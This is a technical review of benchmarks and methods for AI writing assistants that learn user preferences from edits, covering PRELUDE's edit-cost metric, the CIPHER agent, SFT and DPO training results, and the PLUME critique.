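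In practice, revisions are sometimes longer than the drafts. One of Misra and colleagues' agents, trained on comparisons between drafts and revisions, had an average edit cost of 1.08 on summaries, so the revision must have been longer than the draft in at least some rounds. PRELUDE's figures imply the same. Its no-learning agent wrote about 44,000 tokens of summaries per run, and GPT-4's revisions totaled 48,269 edits on average. The total could exceed the number of tokens in the drafts only if some revisions were longer than their drafts.

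Dividing by the draft's length gives extra weight to cases where the agent wrote too little. It also gives the agent an incentive to write longer drafts, because the agent can influence the divisor.

The raw sum has a different weakness. Gao and colleagues chose it because it measures the user's total effort, but they point out that outliers can distort it because the distance in a single round has no fixed limit. Suppose 190 rounds take 20 edits each and ten rounds on long documents take 600 each. The long documents make up 5% of the rounds but account for 6,000 of the 9,800 edits, or 61%. An agent that improved on all the short texts could still appear to have learned little.

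Normalising gives every round similar weight, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each write a 20-token email and a 400-token summary, and the revisions are no longer than the drafts. The user makes 10 edits to the first agent's email and 100 to its summary, compared with 2 and 160 for the second agent. The first agent has the lower raw cost (110 against 162), but the second has the lower average normalised cost (0.25 against 0.375). If rewriting a long summary is more work than rewriting a short email, the raw sum is the better guide to the user's total burden, while the normalised cost better reflects how well a typical draft fits.

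Misra and colleagues may have used both raw and normalised edit costs. One of their methods chooses among several trained agents during the 200 rounds by comparing the agents' average costs so far, with an allowance for those it has tried less often. They set the size of this allowance to 150, based on the original model's approximate average edit cost. But that model's normalised costs average between 0.49 and 0.95, so 150 makes sense only as a raw number of edits. The method probably tried to lower the raw cost, while the paper reports its results in normalised costs.

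### Expected cost and regret

A cumulative cost describes one run with one series of documents. To measure how good an agent is in general, Misra and colleagues use averages, starting with the expected cost *c*(*x*, *y*) of a single draft. If the user would accept a draft 70% of the time and otherwise make 200 edits, its expected cost is 0.3 × 200 = 60.

An agent's policy is the rule by which it writes: for each context *x*, it gives every possible draft *y* a probability π(*y* | *x*). The expected cost of the policy is

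*J*(π) = E[*c*(*x*, *y*)],

where the average E is over the contexts that users bring and the drafts that the policy produces. An agent that learns can change its policy from round to round, and PRELUDE's agents do so by changing what they put in the prompt.

Misra and colleagues add a charge for moving away from the original model, π_ref:

*J*_β(π) = E[*c*(*x*, *y*) + β log(π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*))].

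The policy with the lowest *J*_β is the target agent from their model of the user, π\*. Substituting its formula into this expression shows that any other policy exceeds the minimum by β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π\*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence is zero only when the policies agree. The regret over *T* rounds is the sum of these gaps:

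Reg_*T* = Σ (*J*_β(π_*t*) − *J*_β(π\*)),

where π_*t* is the policy in round *t*.

Without the extra charge, regret is the number of avoidable edits. Suppose the target agent has an expected cost of 10 per round, and a learning agent has an expected cost of 40 per round for its first 50 rounds and 15 for the next 150. The learning agent's expected cumulative cost is 4,250, compared with 2,000 for the target, so its regret is 2,250. Two-thirds of that regret comes from the first 50 rounds, before the agent has learned much. The target's cumulative cost is the same for every agent facing the same user and contexts, so ranking agents by expected cumulative cost gives the same order as ranking them by this simpler form of regret.

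The simpler form can be negative because the target agent's drafts need some extra editing in exchange for staying close to the original model. An agent that always wrote the draft needing the fewest edits would have a lower edit cost. "Best policy" therefore means the best compromise between reducing edits and staying close to the original model.

Misra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the user, an agent can keep its regret from growing faster than about √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. At that rate, four times as many rounds lead to about twice the total regret and about half the average regret per round. The learning algorithms of Shivaswamy and Joachims have a similar guarantee.

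In each stage of the proof, the agent writes drafts with a fixed policy, collects the revisions, and then trains to imitate them. Editing closes at least a fraction γ_min of the distance to the target, but imitating a limited number of revisions adds error. Each stage therefore has to be longer than the last for the error to keep shrinking at the same rate. If γ_min is 0.2, each stage is a little over 1.5 times as long as the one before.

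The proof also assumes that the edit cost never exceeds a maximum, *c*_max. If a policy is within a total variation distance of ε from the target, its expected cost can exceed the target's by at most 2ε*c*_max. With ε at 0.01 and texts that never need more than 1,000 edits, the policy could require up to 20 more edits per round than the target, on average. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text makes *c*_max equal to 1. The raw distance and the distance divided by the draft's length have no maximum unless revision length is limited.

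The benchmarks are too short for this kind of learning. Each round provides only one revision of one draft, and Misra and colleagues note that 200 rounds may not be enough to fine-tune a model fully, so their agents train on past edits first. No one can calculate the regret in their experiments because the target agent's expected cost is unknown.

### Reading a cost against the oracle and no-learning agents

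A cumulative cost of 27,000 edits means little on its own. In PRELUDE's summary task, the no-learning agent averaged 48,269 edits over three runs and the oracle agent 6,573. In the email task, the figures were 31,103 and 1,851. An agent's position between them is

(*C*_none − *C*)/(*C*_none − *C*_oracle),

where *C* is its own cumulative cost, *C*_none is the no-learning agent's and *C*_oracle is the oracle's. A cost of 27,000 would put an agent about 51% of the way to the oracle on summaries, but only 14% of the way on emails.

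The gap in edit cost between the two reference agents also tests the benchmark. If knowing the hidden profile didn't lower the edit cost, an agent would gain nothing by learning it. Gao and colleagues take the large gap as evidence that their tasks are well designed. All their agents use GPT-4, so the gap mostly reflects what each agent knows about the user rather than how well its model writes.

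Neither reference point is a strict limit. A better writer or a better prompt could outperform the oracle with the same information, and an agent that draws the wrong conclusions from past edits can do worse than one that ignores them.

The oracle's cost also varies between runs. On summaries, its standard deviation over the three runs was 1,451, or 22% of its average, compared with 2% for the no-learning agent. The all-or-nothing acceptance check probably contributes. If a rejected summary takes about 240 edits, the no-learning agent's average per round, the oracle's total corresponds to about 27 rejections in 200 rounds. Six more or fewer rejections would change that total by about one standard deviation.

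Gao and colleagues reduce the effect of chance on comparisons by giving every agent the same documents in the same order within a run. A long article that is hard to summarise then adds to every agent's cost. The documents change between runs, which accounts for some of the variation in cost from run to run.

Misra and colleagues include a no-learning agent, the original model without fine-tuning, but no oracle. They instead compare each method with the best method they tested in each of four settings (two tasks, each with training on a strong or a weak user). They then report each method's largest gap. A small gap means that the method is close to the best in every setting, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining edits an agent could have avoided by knowing the profile.

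## How far learning agents lower the cost

An agent can learn from edits without changing its underlying language model. Gao and colleagues' agents keep a record of past edits and add what they learn to the prompt. Gao and colleagues argue that training a separate model for every user would be too expensive, and that further training could invalidate the safety testing a model passed before release. Misra and colleagues instead train the model on thousands of past edits.

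### How CIPHER works

Gao and colleagues call their learning agent CIPHER. In each round it goes through five steps:

1. A small language model, either MPNet or BERT, turns the new context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. CIPHER compares this vector with those of earlier contexts and retrieves the *k* most similar, along with the preference it inferred for each. *k* is 1 or 5.
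2. If *k* is 5, GPT-4 merges the five preferences into one short phrase that keeps what most of them have in common.
3. GPT-4 writes the draft from the context and this phrase.
4. The user accepts or edits the draft. If the edit distance is above a set tolerance, GPT-4 compares the draft with the revision and describes the user's preference in a new phrase. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the phrase it used in step 3.
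5. CIPHER stores the phrase with the context's vector.

If the new context is a note to a friend about a missed birthday dinner, CIPHER might retrieve the note about the sprained ankle, for which it had inferred "informal, no closing", and four other notes to friends. It merges the phrases inferred for all five, writes a casual email, and learns something new only if the user still makes substantial changes.

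CIPHER keeps the old phrase after a small edit because GPT-4 would infer from so little change that the user has no preferences. But the simulated user can accept a draft that satisfies only part of its hidden profile. CIPHER then stores an incomplete phrase as if it were correct, and may retrieve it many times.

Besides the oracle and no-learning agents, the comparison includes four simpler kinds of agent:

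- The explore-then-exploit agent infers one preference from its first five rounds and uses it for the other 195.
- The continual agent also uses one preference for every kind of document, but infers it again each round from all past edits.
- ICL-edit (in-context learning) retrieves five similar past cases and puts their drafts and revisions in the prompt as examples.
- CoT-edit (chain of thought) receives the same kind of examples, but has to describe the user's preference before writing.

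### PRELUDE's results from 2024

GPT-4 played both the agent and the user in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the average cumulative cost over three runs, its standard deviation, and the cost per draft (the cumulative cost divided by 200). In the agents' names, the number is *k* and the last part is the model that produces the vectors.

| Agent | Summaries, total | Per draft | Emails, total | Per draft |
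|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 6,573 ± 1,451 | 33 | 1,851 ± 243 | 9 |
| No learning | 48,269 ± 957 | 241 | 31,103 ± 900 | 156 |
| Explore-then-exploit | 65,218 ± 17,466 | 326 | 24,562 ± 1,022 | 123 |
| Continual | 57,915 ± 2,210 | 290 | 26,852 ± 1,464 | 134 |
| ICL-edit-5-MPNET | 38,560 ± 1,044 | 193 | 32,405 ± 1,307 | 162 |
| ICL-edit-5-BERT | 39,734 ± 1,929 | 199 | 30,949 ± 3,250 | 155 |
| CoT-edit-5-MPNET | 40,747 ± 1,874 | 204 | 24,292 ± 3,503 | 121 |
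| CoT-edit-5-BERT | 41,088 ± 1,846 | 205 | 24,301 ± 1,382 | 122 |
| CIPHER-1-MPNET | 33,926 ± 4,000 | 170 | 10,781 ± 1,711 | 54 |
| CIPHER-5-MPNET | 32,974 ± 195 | 165 | 10,058 ± 1,709 | 50 |
| CIPHER-1-BERT | 37,637 ± 3,025 | 188 | 12,634 ± 4,868 | 63 |
| CIPHER-5-BERT | 35,811 ± 3,384 | 179 | 8,391 ± 3,038 | 42 |

On summaries, the best CIPHER variant reduced editing from 241 tokens per draft to 165, which is 37% of the reduction the oracle achieved. On emails, the best variant reduced it from 156 to 42, or 78% of the oracle's reduction.

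The two agents that apply one preference to everything did worse on summaries than the agent that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that using a wrong preference produces a draft further from what the user wants than using none. For example, an agent that has just learned to write for children will do badly on a research abstract. The explore-then-exploit agent's large standard deviation on summaries fits this explanation, since everything it learns depends on which documents come first.

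Showing GPT-4 past edits as examples helped with summaries but not with emails. It also took many tokens, because every prompt contained five drafts and five revisions. On summaries, ICL-edit-5-MPNET processed about 800,000 tokens per run, compared with 300,000 for CIPHER-5-MPNET and 150,000 for the no-learning agent.

The share of CIPHER's drafts that the user accepted without edits rose only slightly over the 200 rounds. Gao and colleagues conclude that part of the reduction in editing came from smaller edits to drafts that the user still rejected.

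In an analysis of CIPHER's failures on summaries, the most common problem was inferring the preference from an edit. CIPHER often missed "brief", "short sentences" and the second-person narrative. The simulated user's behavior may partly explain the misses on brevity, since some of its revisions were longer than the drafts even when its profile asked for short texts. Other errors occurred when GPT-4 merged the retrieved phrases. If some mentioned a second-person narrative and others just a narrative, GPT-4 often kept only the more general wording.

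CIPHER also applied some preferences for one kind of document to another. In round 199, the preference it inferred for a film review correctly included a question-and-answer format but added "whimsical", which fits the news profile but not the film one.

### Accuracy and retrieval

Gao and colleagues also measured preference accuracy, the share of rounds in which the agent's inferred preference was closer to the correct profile than to any other source's profile. They measured closeness with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. Random guessing would score 20% on summaries and 25% on emails.

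| CIPHER variant | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER-1-MPNET | 52% | 44% |
| CIPHER-5-MPNET | 48% | 47% |
| CIPHER-1-BERT | 57% | 49% |
| CIPHER-5-BERT | 48% | 36% |

All four variants were more accurate than chance. On emails, CIPHER-5-BERT had the lowest edit cost and the lowest accuracy of the four. CIPHER-1-BERT had the highest accuracy and the highest edit cost on both tasks. With three runs, this pattern could be random variation, but it doesn't support the idea that the agent with the best description of the user writes drafts that need the least editing.

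The email results are harder to explain, because CIPHER made its largest savings there even though it apparently could not tell the sources apart. On summaries, between 66% and 82% of the contexts it retrieved came from the same source as the new one. On emails, only about 26% did for every variant, no better than picking past notes at random. CIPHER may have learned a general email style that the user tolerated in most cases.

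The retrieval figure is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy. When *k* is 1, CIPHER copies the preference from the retrieved case. If that case came from a random source, the copied preference should match the correct profile about a quarter of the time, not 44% or 49%. A post about a personal problem also shouldn't be hard to distinguish from texts about research papers. Perhaps Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on the preference that CIPHER inferred after seeing the edit, or one of the figures is wrong.

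### Three runs and nine profiles

Learning clearly reduced the cost in this benchmark, since the gap between CIPHER and the no-learning agent is many times larger than the variation between runs. The ranking of the CIPHER variants is much less certain. CIPHER-5-BERT beat CIPHER-5-MPNET on emails by 1,667 edits, which is less than either variant's standard deviation (3,038 and 1,709).

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If costs are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For CIPHER-5-MPNET on summaries, the measured 195 is compatible with a true value above 1,200, so its apparent consistency may be due to chance.

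More runs would not make up for having so few profiles, because each run uses new documents but the same nine lists of preferences, all written by the same researchers. An agent that happens to be good at recognising bullet points will benefit in every run. Ranking learning methods for users in general would require a large and varied sample of preferences. On PLUME, which has different profiles and no editing, in-context learning beats CIPHER.

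GPT-4 also had to explain only its own edits, which it may find easier than explaining a person's.

### Reruns with later models

*PREDICT* (2024) and the 2025 PLUME paper, by the same researchers, reran PRELUDE's tasks, the latter with a GPT-4o user. They used five runs instead of three and gave the agents the source of each document, so the agents did not have to recognise it.

In the 2025 rerun, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that CIPHER with *k* = 5 reduced the cost of a summary from 108 tokens to 34. The oracle's cost was about 1, so CIPHER achieved 69% of the oracle's reduction, compared with 37% for the best variant in the original experiment. Knowing the source probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the models also differed. PROSE, their own method, reduced the cost to 9.

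On emails, CIPHER with *k* = 1 reduced the cost from 48 tokens per draft to 12, but it again described the user poorly, with a preference accuracy of only 3%, far below chance.

Edit costs can't be compared directly across experiments because they depend heavily on the models used. The no-learning agent doesn't use the source, yet its summaries needed 241 edits each in the original experiment and 108 in the rerun. Even the two reruns differ, with 31 edits per email in *PREDICT* and 48 in the later paper.

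The simulation in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* is a simplified version of PRELUDE. A GPT-4o agent wrote 20 summaries for a user simulated by GPT-4o, whose audience was always the same, such as young children or managers. One learning agent was given the user's five latest edits, and another kept a list of inferred preferences. On average, both did better from the second summary onwards than an agent without personalisation, but neither improved after that. For managers, learning made little difference, apparently because GPT-4o's usual style already suited them.

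Although this work appeared in 2026, it used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. There appear to be no published PRELUDE results for models released in 2026, so these costs do not describe current models. Newer models might infer more from each edit, but a newer simulated user might also be stricter, so it is hard to predict whether the costs would rise or fall.

### Training on past edits

CIPHER starts with no edits, whereas Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. A person who sends ten emails a day would take almost three years to produce 10,000, though people with similar preferences could pool their edits.

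The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the revisions. If *x* is the context and *y′* the revision, training maximises the average of

log π(*y′* | *x*),

where π(*y′* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model writes *y′*. The original draft has no role in this calculation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns from the difference between the draft *y* and the revision. It maximises the average of

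log σ( *b* · [ log(π(*y′* | *x*)/π_ref(*y′* | *x*)) − log(π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)) ] ),

where π_ref is the original model, *b* is a constant and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression rises when training makes the revision more probable relative to the draft. If the user accepted the draft, the two texts are the same and the bracket is always zero, so DPO learns nothing from that round. SFT does learn from it, because it treats the accepted draft as a text to imitate.

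A third method adds the SFT and DPO objectives. The DPO objective can improve even when the draft and the revision both become less probable, as long as the draft's probability falls further. The SFT objective counteracts this by rewarding the model for keeping the revision probable.

The last method does no further training. It takes the three trained models and chooses one for each round with a bandit algorithm, a procedure for choosing among options whose average results are unknown. After trying each model once, it picks the one with the lowest value of

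*C*/*N* − α√(log *t*/*N*),

where *C* is the model's total cost so far, *N* is the number of times it has written a draft, *t* is the current round and α is 150. In round 100, for instance, the second term gives a reduction of 72 edits to a model used 20 times and 42 to one used 60 times. The algorithm would therefore choose the first model even if its average cost were 20 edits higher.

Misra and colleagues also analysed a reinforcement learning approach in which the model would learn to predict the edit cost of a draft and then write drafts with a low predicted cost. They did not test it because the version in their theory is too hard to compute.

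### What the theory predicted

The predictions rest on the model of the user as a random editor, including the balance equation and γ_min, the minimum chance that one edit produces the best text. For SFT, Misra and colleagues prove that the trained model's gap from the target agent is at most

ε + a constant × (1 − γ_min) × *D*,

where *D* is the distance between the original model and the target. The first part, ε, shrinks as the number of edits grows, and halving it takes about four times as many. The second part stays the same however many edits there are, so SFT should work well with a strong user and poorly with a weak one.

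The prediction for DPO starts from a pair of texts, *y* and *y′*, one of which is the draft and the other the revision. Either the original model wrote *y* and the user changed it to *y′*, or the reverse happened. The probability that *y′* is the revision is

π_ref(*y*) *q*(*y′* | *y*) / [π_ref(*y*) *q*(*y′* | *y*) + π_ref(*y′*) *q*(*y* | *y′*)],

where *q* gives the user's editing probabilities and the context *x* is left out for brevity. The balance equation replaces the ratio of the two *q* terms with a ratio of the target agent's probabilities. The π_ref terms then cancel, leaving

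σ((*c*(*y*) − *c*(*y′*))/β),

where *c* is the expected cost and β is the constant that sets how much cost matters to the target agent. (The paper's last line omits the division by β.) If *y* costs 20 more edits than *y′* on average and β is 10, *y′* is the revision 88% of the time. This is the form of data that DPO assumes, and γ_min does not appear in it.

With enough edits, DPO can therefore get as close to the target as desired, even with a weak user, but the number required may be enormous. It depends on how well the original model's drafts cover the kinds of text that other models would write, and it grows very quickly with *V*_max, a bound on how far a trained model's probabilities can move from the original's. One factor in the formula is 1/σ′(−*V*_max)², where σ′ is the slope of σ. If *V*_max is 10, this factor is almost 500 million. The theorem describes when DPO should succeed,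 but is little help in judging whether 20,000 edits are enough.

### Results with strong and weak users

Each trained model then wrote 200 drafts for the strong user, regardless of which user had supplied its training data. The table gives the average edit cost divided by the draft's length, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
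|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.01 |
| SFT | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.19 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.03 |
| DPO | 1.08 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.00 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.49 ± 0.01 |
| Bandit | 0.28 ± 0.13 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.37 ± 0.04 |

The untrained model faces the same test in the strong and weak columns, so its differences of up to 0.02 come from chance alone.

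The prediction for SFT held on summaries. Imitating the strong user nearly halved the cost, while imitating the weak user barely changed it. On emails, the difference between 0.42 and 0.45 is too small to be strong evidence.

On emails, DPO's results fit the theory. It did equally well with either user's edits, and it did better than SFT when both were trained on the weak user's edits. On summaries, it did worse after training on the strong user's edits than on the weak user's, and worse than the untrained model. The theory allows for failure when there are too few edits or the drafts cover too little, but it doesn't explain why better edits led to a worse model. The DPO models also tended to repeat themselves, which may have contributed to the poor results.

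These results test the theory only loosely, because Misra and colleagues assumed that the strong user has a higher γ_min without measuring it for either user.

Misra and colleagues reduced the cost most by combining SFT and DPO, a method for which they have no theorem. The combination cut the cost by 78% on summaries edited by the strong user, far more than either method alone, but barely reduced it on emails edited by the weak user. They suspect that they gave SFT the wrong weight. They had chosen the weight by checking how well the model predicted 200 held-out revisions. SFT optimises this prediction, and a model can predict revisions well without its own text needing fewer edits.

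Even the best summary agent sometimes misidentified the kind of document. It wrote questions and answers for a research text whose profile specified emojis and foreshadowing, and ordinary prose for a text that should have had questions and answers. CIPHER had similar trouble identifying sources, so training on thousands of edits did not remove the problem.

The bandit was rarely the best method but never did very badly. Its largest gap from the best method in any setting was 0.159, effectively tied with the combined method's 0.161 for the smallest of all. On emails with the strong user's edits, the bandit's average cost was slightly higher than that of every model it chose from. Chance or the algorithm's apparent use of raw costs could explain this.

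The summary results also suggest that the algorithm used raw costs. With normalised costs, the allowance would have been much larger than the differences between models, so the algorithm would have used all three about equally. The average cost with the strong user's edits would then have been about 0.61, not 0.28.

### A different user at test time

An assistant's users may not be the people whose edits trained it, so Misra and colleagues also tested the trained agents with Llama 3.3 70B as the user.

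| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| SFT | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SFT and DPO combined | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Bandit | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

All 20 costs, including those of the untrained model, are lower with the Llama user than with the Qwen user because the Llama user edits less. One possible reason is that the agents are also Llama models, so their writing may be closer to its own.

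The reduction in edit cost relative to the untrained model is a better measure of what carried over between users. On summaries with the strong user's edits, SFT reduced the cost by 43% with the Qwen user and 42% with the Llama user, and the combined method reduced it by 78% with both. The agents had therefore learned more than one editor's habits.

Some comparisons between methods did change. DPO lost its small lead over SFT on summaries with the weak user's edits, and the combined method moved clearly ahead of DPO on emails with the strong user's edits. But replacing the model behind the simulated user changes only how that user interprets and applies a profile. Both users had the same written preferences, so the test does not show how the agents would do with someone whose tastes differ from those in the training data.

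## Whether the cost reflects the hidden preferences

Gao and colleagues assume that an agent that infers the hidden profile correctly will cause the least possible editing, so the edit cost should fall steadily as the agent's description of the user improves. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this in *PREDICT* and again in their 2025 paper, and found that the edit cost is only loosely related to the agent's knowledge of the user. They attribute this to PRELUDE's measures, editing procedure and profiles, and they built PLUME to replace them.

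### The correlation test

For the test, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave every subset of each hidden profile to a separate agent, so no agent had to learn. The Wikipedia profile, "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", has three items and therefore eight subsets. One agent gets no preferences, another gets only "bullet points", and so on up to the agent that gets the whole list. A profile of *n* items yields 2^*n* agents, and each agent did its task with five random seeds.

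For every agent, they then compared preference quality *P*, which is how well the agent's description fits the user, with draft quality *G*, which is how well its text does. PRELUDE measures *P* by accuracy (whether the description is closer to the right profile than to any other) and *G* by edit distance. The Pearson correlation,

ρ = Cov(*P*, *G*)/(σ_*P* σ_*G*),

is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Since a low edit distance is good, a sound benchmark should give a value close to −1.

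In PRELUDE the correlation was −0.43. In a variant where the user ignores the draft and writes a new text from the article or notes, it shrank to −0.09. In PLUME, where the user also writes separately, it was 0.01. PLUME's own two measures, both GPT-4o ratings, had a correlation of 0.73. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, about 18% for −0.43 and 53% for 0.73.

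The same test in *PREDICT* gave correlations of −0.35 for PRELUDE, −0.03 for the user who writes afresh and −0.07 for PLUME, so the broad pattern is stable, but the details are less so. On emails alone, the PRELUDE correlation was 0.05 in 2024, so more accurate agents needed very slightly more editing, but it was −0.26 in 2025.

The overall figure for PRELUDE mostly describes summaries, where the 2025 correlation was −0.47. The news profile has six items and therefore 64 subsets, which make up about a third of the agents in the PRELUDE test. Each agent wrote few drafts (five in *PREDICT*), while PRELUDE adds up edits over 200 rounds. Chance has much more influence on five drafts than on 200, so a cost that looks noisy in this test could still rank two learning agents correctly.

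### Two haikus and a sentence

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate the problem with edit distance using three GPT-4o summaries of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. They asked for a haiku twice, using the same prompt, and for a single short sentence once. The first haiku is "A sausage in bun, / Toppings vary near and far, / Hot dog, rich in roots." The second begins "Grilled or steamed sausage" and ends "Street food's warm embrace". The short sentence defines a hot dog and lists some toppings.

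| Texts compared | Edit distance | Divided by the longer text | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two haikus | 17 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| First haiku and sentence | 16 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Second haiku and sentence | 17 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

By edit distance, the first haiku is closer to the plain sentence than to the other haiku. The first haiku and the sentence happen to share "A", "sausage", "in" and "bun" in the same order, so the program can keep those words. The number of syllables in each line, which makes a text a haiku, does not affect the distance. BERTScore, which is higher for texts closer in meaning, matches the first haiku with the other haiku instead of the sentence. An LLM judge that scored each text for "use a haiku" gave both haikus the highest mark and the sentence the lowest.

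A difference of one edit is too small to mean much. More importantly, all three distances are close to their maximum of 20 or 21. When GPT-4o writes two short texts separately, they share so few words in the same order that the distance is large even when their style is the same.

PRELUDE, however, never compares separately written texts. If the user likes haikus, either haiku should pass the acceptance check and cost nothing. The user would reject the sentence and turn it into a haiku, at a cost of perhaps 16 or 17 edits. The example therefore explains PRELUDE's correlation of −0.43 much less well than the −0.09 for a user who writes afresh. Chance still affects the cost of a rejected draft, since GPT-4o could turn the same sentence into many different haikus.

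### What a draft leaves behind

An editing user starts from the agent's text, which makes the distance more informative but also lets the agent influence the user. In a second hot-dog example, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suppose that an agent has wrongly inferred a preference for questions and answers, when the user actually prefers a style suited to young children. The agent writes and answers four questions about what a hot dog is, how people prepare it, where it comes from and where it is most popular.

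The simulated user rejects this draft and edits it. It changes "dish" to "yummy snack" and the toppings to "fun stuff", but keeps all four questions with small changes of wording. When GPT-4o summarised the same article for young children without seeing a draft, it wrote two ordinary paragraphs and no questions.

An agent that learns by comparing the draft with the revision would see that the user changed the vocabulary but kept the format. It would have no reason to drop its mistaken idea, and might well take the questions the user kept as confirmation. The edit cost is also lower than if the user had replaced the format.

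Whether this is a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. The user's profile doesn't mention questions, so the revision satisfies the profile. If the cost is supposed to measure the work of making a draft acceptable, the user was right to leave the questions alone. But if the revisions are supposed to show how the user would write unaided, the draft has biased them.

Real users probably behave in a similar way. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* reports that people often cut sentences from a draft without rephrasing anything, and treats this as support for this part of the critique. It also notes that the obvious solution, having the assistant ask people to write their own summaries so that it could learn from them, would make the assistant worse to use.

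### The check and the profiles

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues object that PRELUDE's yes-or-no acceptance check can't distinguish a draft that follows 65% of the profile from one that follows all of it. If the user accepts both, both have an edit cost of zero, and the agent with the poorer description has no incentive to improve it and no edit to learn from.

Removing the check would bring back the needless edits it was added to prevent. When *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* ran its simulation without one, the differences between the learning agents and the baseline also shrank. A graded check, in which the user edits less when the draft is nearly right, might avoid both problems, but PLUME removes editing altogether.

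One complaint about the profiles is that some items barely affect the text, either because they are vague ("skillful foreshadowing") or because language models already write that way ("clear"). Another is that some items recur across profiles, so learning one profile reveals part of another. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues count "short", "brief" or "concise" in four of the five summary profiles. The profiles also differ greatly in complexity, from six items for news to one for film reviews.

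The critics overstate the difference in complexity. Their table lists only "question answering style" for film reviews, but Gao and colleagues' paper adds "direct" and "concise". The count of four profiles is correct only if it includes "concise", so the two complaints rely on different versions of the same profile.

### PLUME's profiles and its score

In each round of PLUME, the agent and the simulated user each write a text from the same article or notes. The agent then sees the user's text and revises its description of the user. Every kind of document belongs to a different user, and the agent knows which user it is writing for. Five users write summaries and four write emails, and each user writes five texts.

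Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wrote new profiles with four items each. The items should overlap as little as possible, not contradict each other, and differ from what a language model writes by default. For news, the user wants a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands in place of "and", and the style of a children's book. For encyclopedia articles, the user wants a rhyming screenplay with modern slang and semicolons. These preferences are easy to detect, but much less plausible than those in PRELUDE, where the user wanted bullet points from Wikipedia to take notes.

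PLUME's main measure of a draft is the preference-match score. GPT-4o reads the draft and one item of the hidden profile, looks for passages that follow or contradict the item, and chooses one of five verdicts from "clearly contradicts" (−2) to "clearly exhibits" (+2). It does this for every item, and the score is the average:

score(*y*, *F*) = (1/|*F*|) Σ *J*(*y*, *p*),

where *y* is the draft, *F* is the hidden profile, |*F*| is its number of items and *J*(*y*, *p*) is the verdict on item *p*. If a news summary clearly satisfies three items but uses "and" throughout, it might score (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/4 = 1. The measure of preference quality is also a rating by GPT-4o, from 0 to 4, of how similar the agent's description is to the true profile.

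The preference-match score supports the complaint that some of PRELUDE's profiles resemble a model's default style. In the 2025 rerun of PRELUDE's email task, the no-learning agent scored 0.86 and the oracle 1.57, so complete knowledge of the profile raised the score by only 0.71 points. In PLUME's email task, it raised the score by 2.86 points.

### Where the higher correlation comes from

PLUME changes the measures, the profiles and the user's behaviour all at once. The full 2025 correlation results help separate these changes. "Similarity rating" is GPT-4o's 0-to-4 rating of the agent's description.

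| Measures compared | PRELUDE | PRELUDE, user writes afresh | PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and edit distance | −0.43 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Similarity rating and edit distance | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy and preference-match score | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Similarity rating and preference-match score | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

In PRELUDE itself, new measures make almost no difference. The correlation was about 0.4 in the right direction whichever pair of measures Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used. On emails, the preference-match score correlated more weakly with accuracy (0.18) than edit distance did (−0.26).

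The preference-match score doesn't use the user's text, so it shouldn't depend on whether the user edits or writes afresh. The small differences between the first two columns in the last two rows are therefore probably due to chance. The last row rises from 0.46 to 0.73 in PLUME, where the main remaining change is the profiles. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving the user distinct, visible preferences rather than from replacing edit distance with a judge.

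Edit distance, however, lost most of its correlation once the user stopped editing. PLUME's figure of 0.01 is evidence against using it to compare two separately written texts, which PRELUDE doesn't do. Dividing the distance by length makes even that comparison more useful. In PLUME, the normalised distance has a correlation of −0.35 with the similarity rating, compared with −0.11 for the raw distance.

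None of the three columns combines PLUME's profiles with a user who edits. Testing that combination would show whether clearer preferences also strengthen the link with edit cost. The experiment should be fairly easy to run, because PLUME's code, released as Apple's *ml-predict*, derives partly from PRELUDE's.

The accuracy measure can overstate how much an agent has learned, which explains why it correlates poorly with the preference-match score even in PLUME. PLUME's profiles hardly overlap, so knowing one item is usually enough to make a description closer to the right profile than to any other. An agent that knows only about the ampersands can count as fully accurate.

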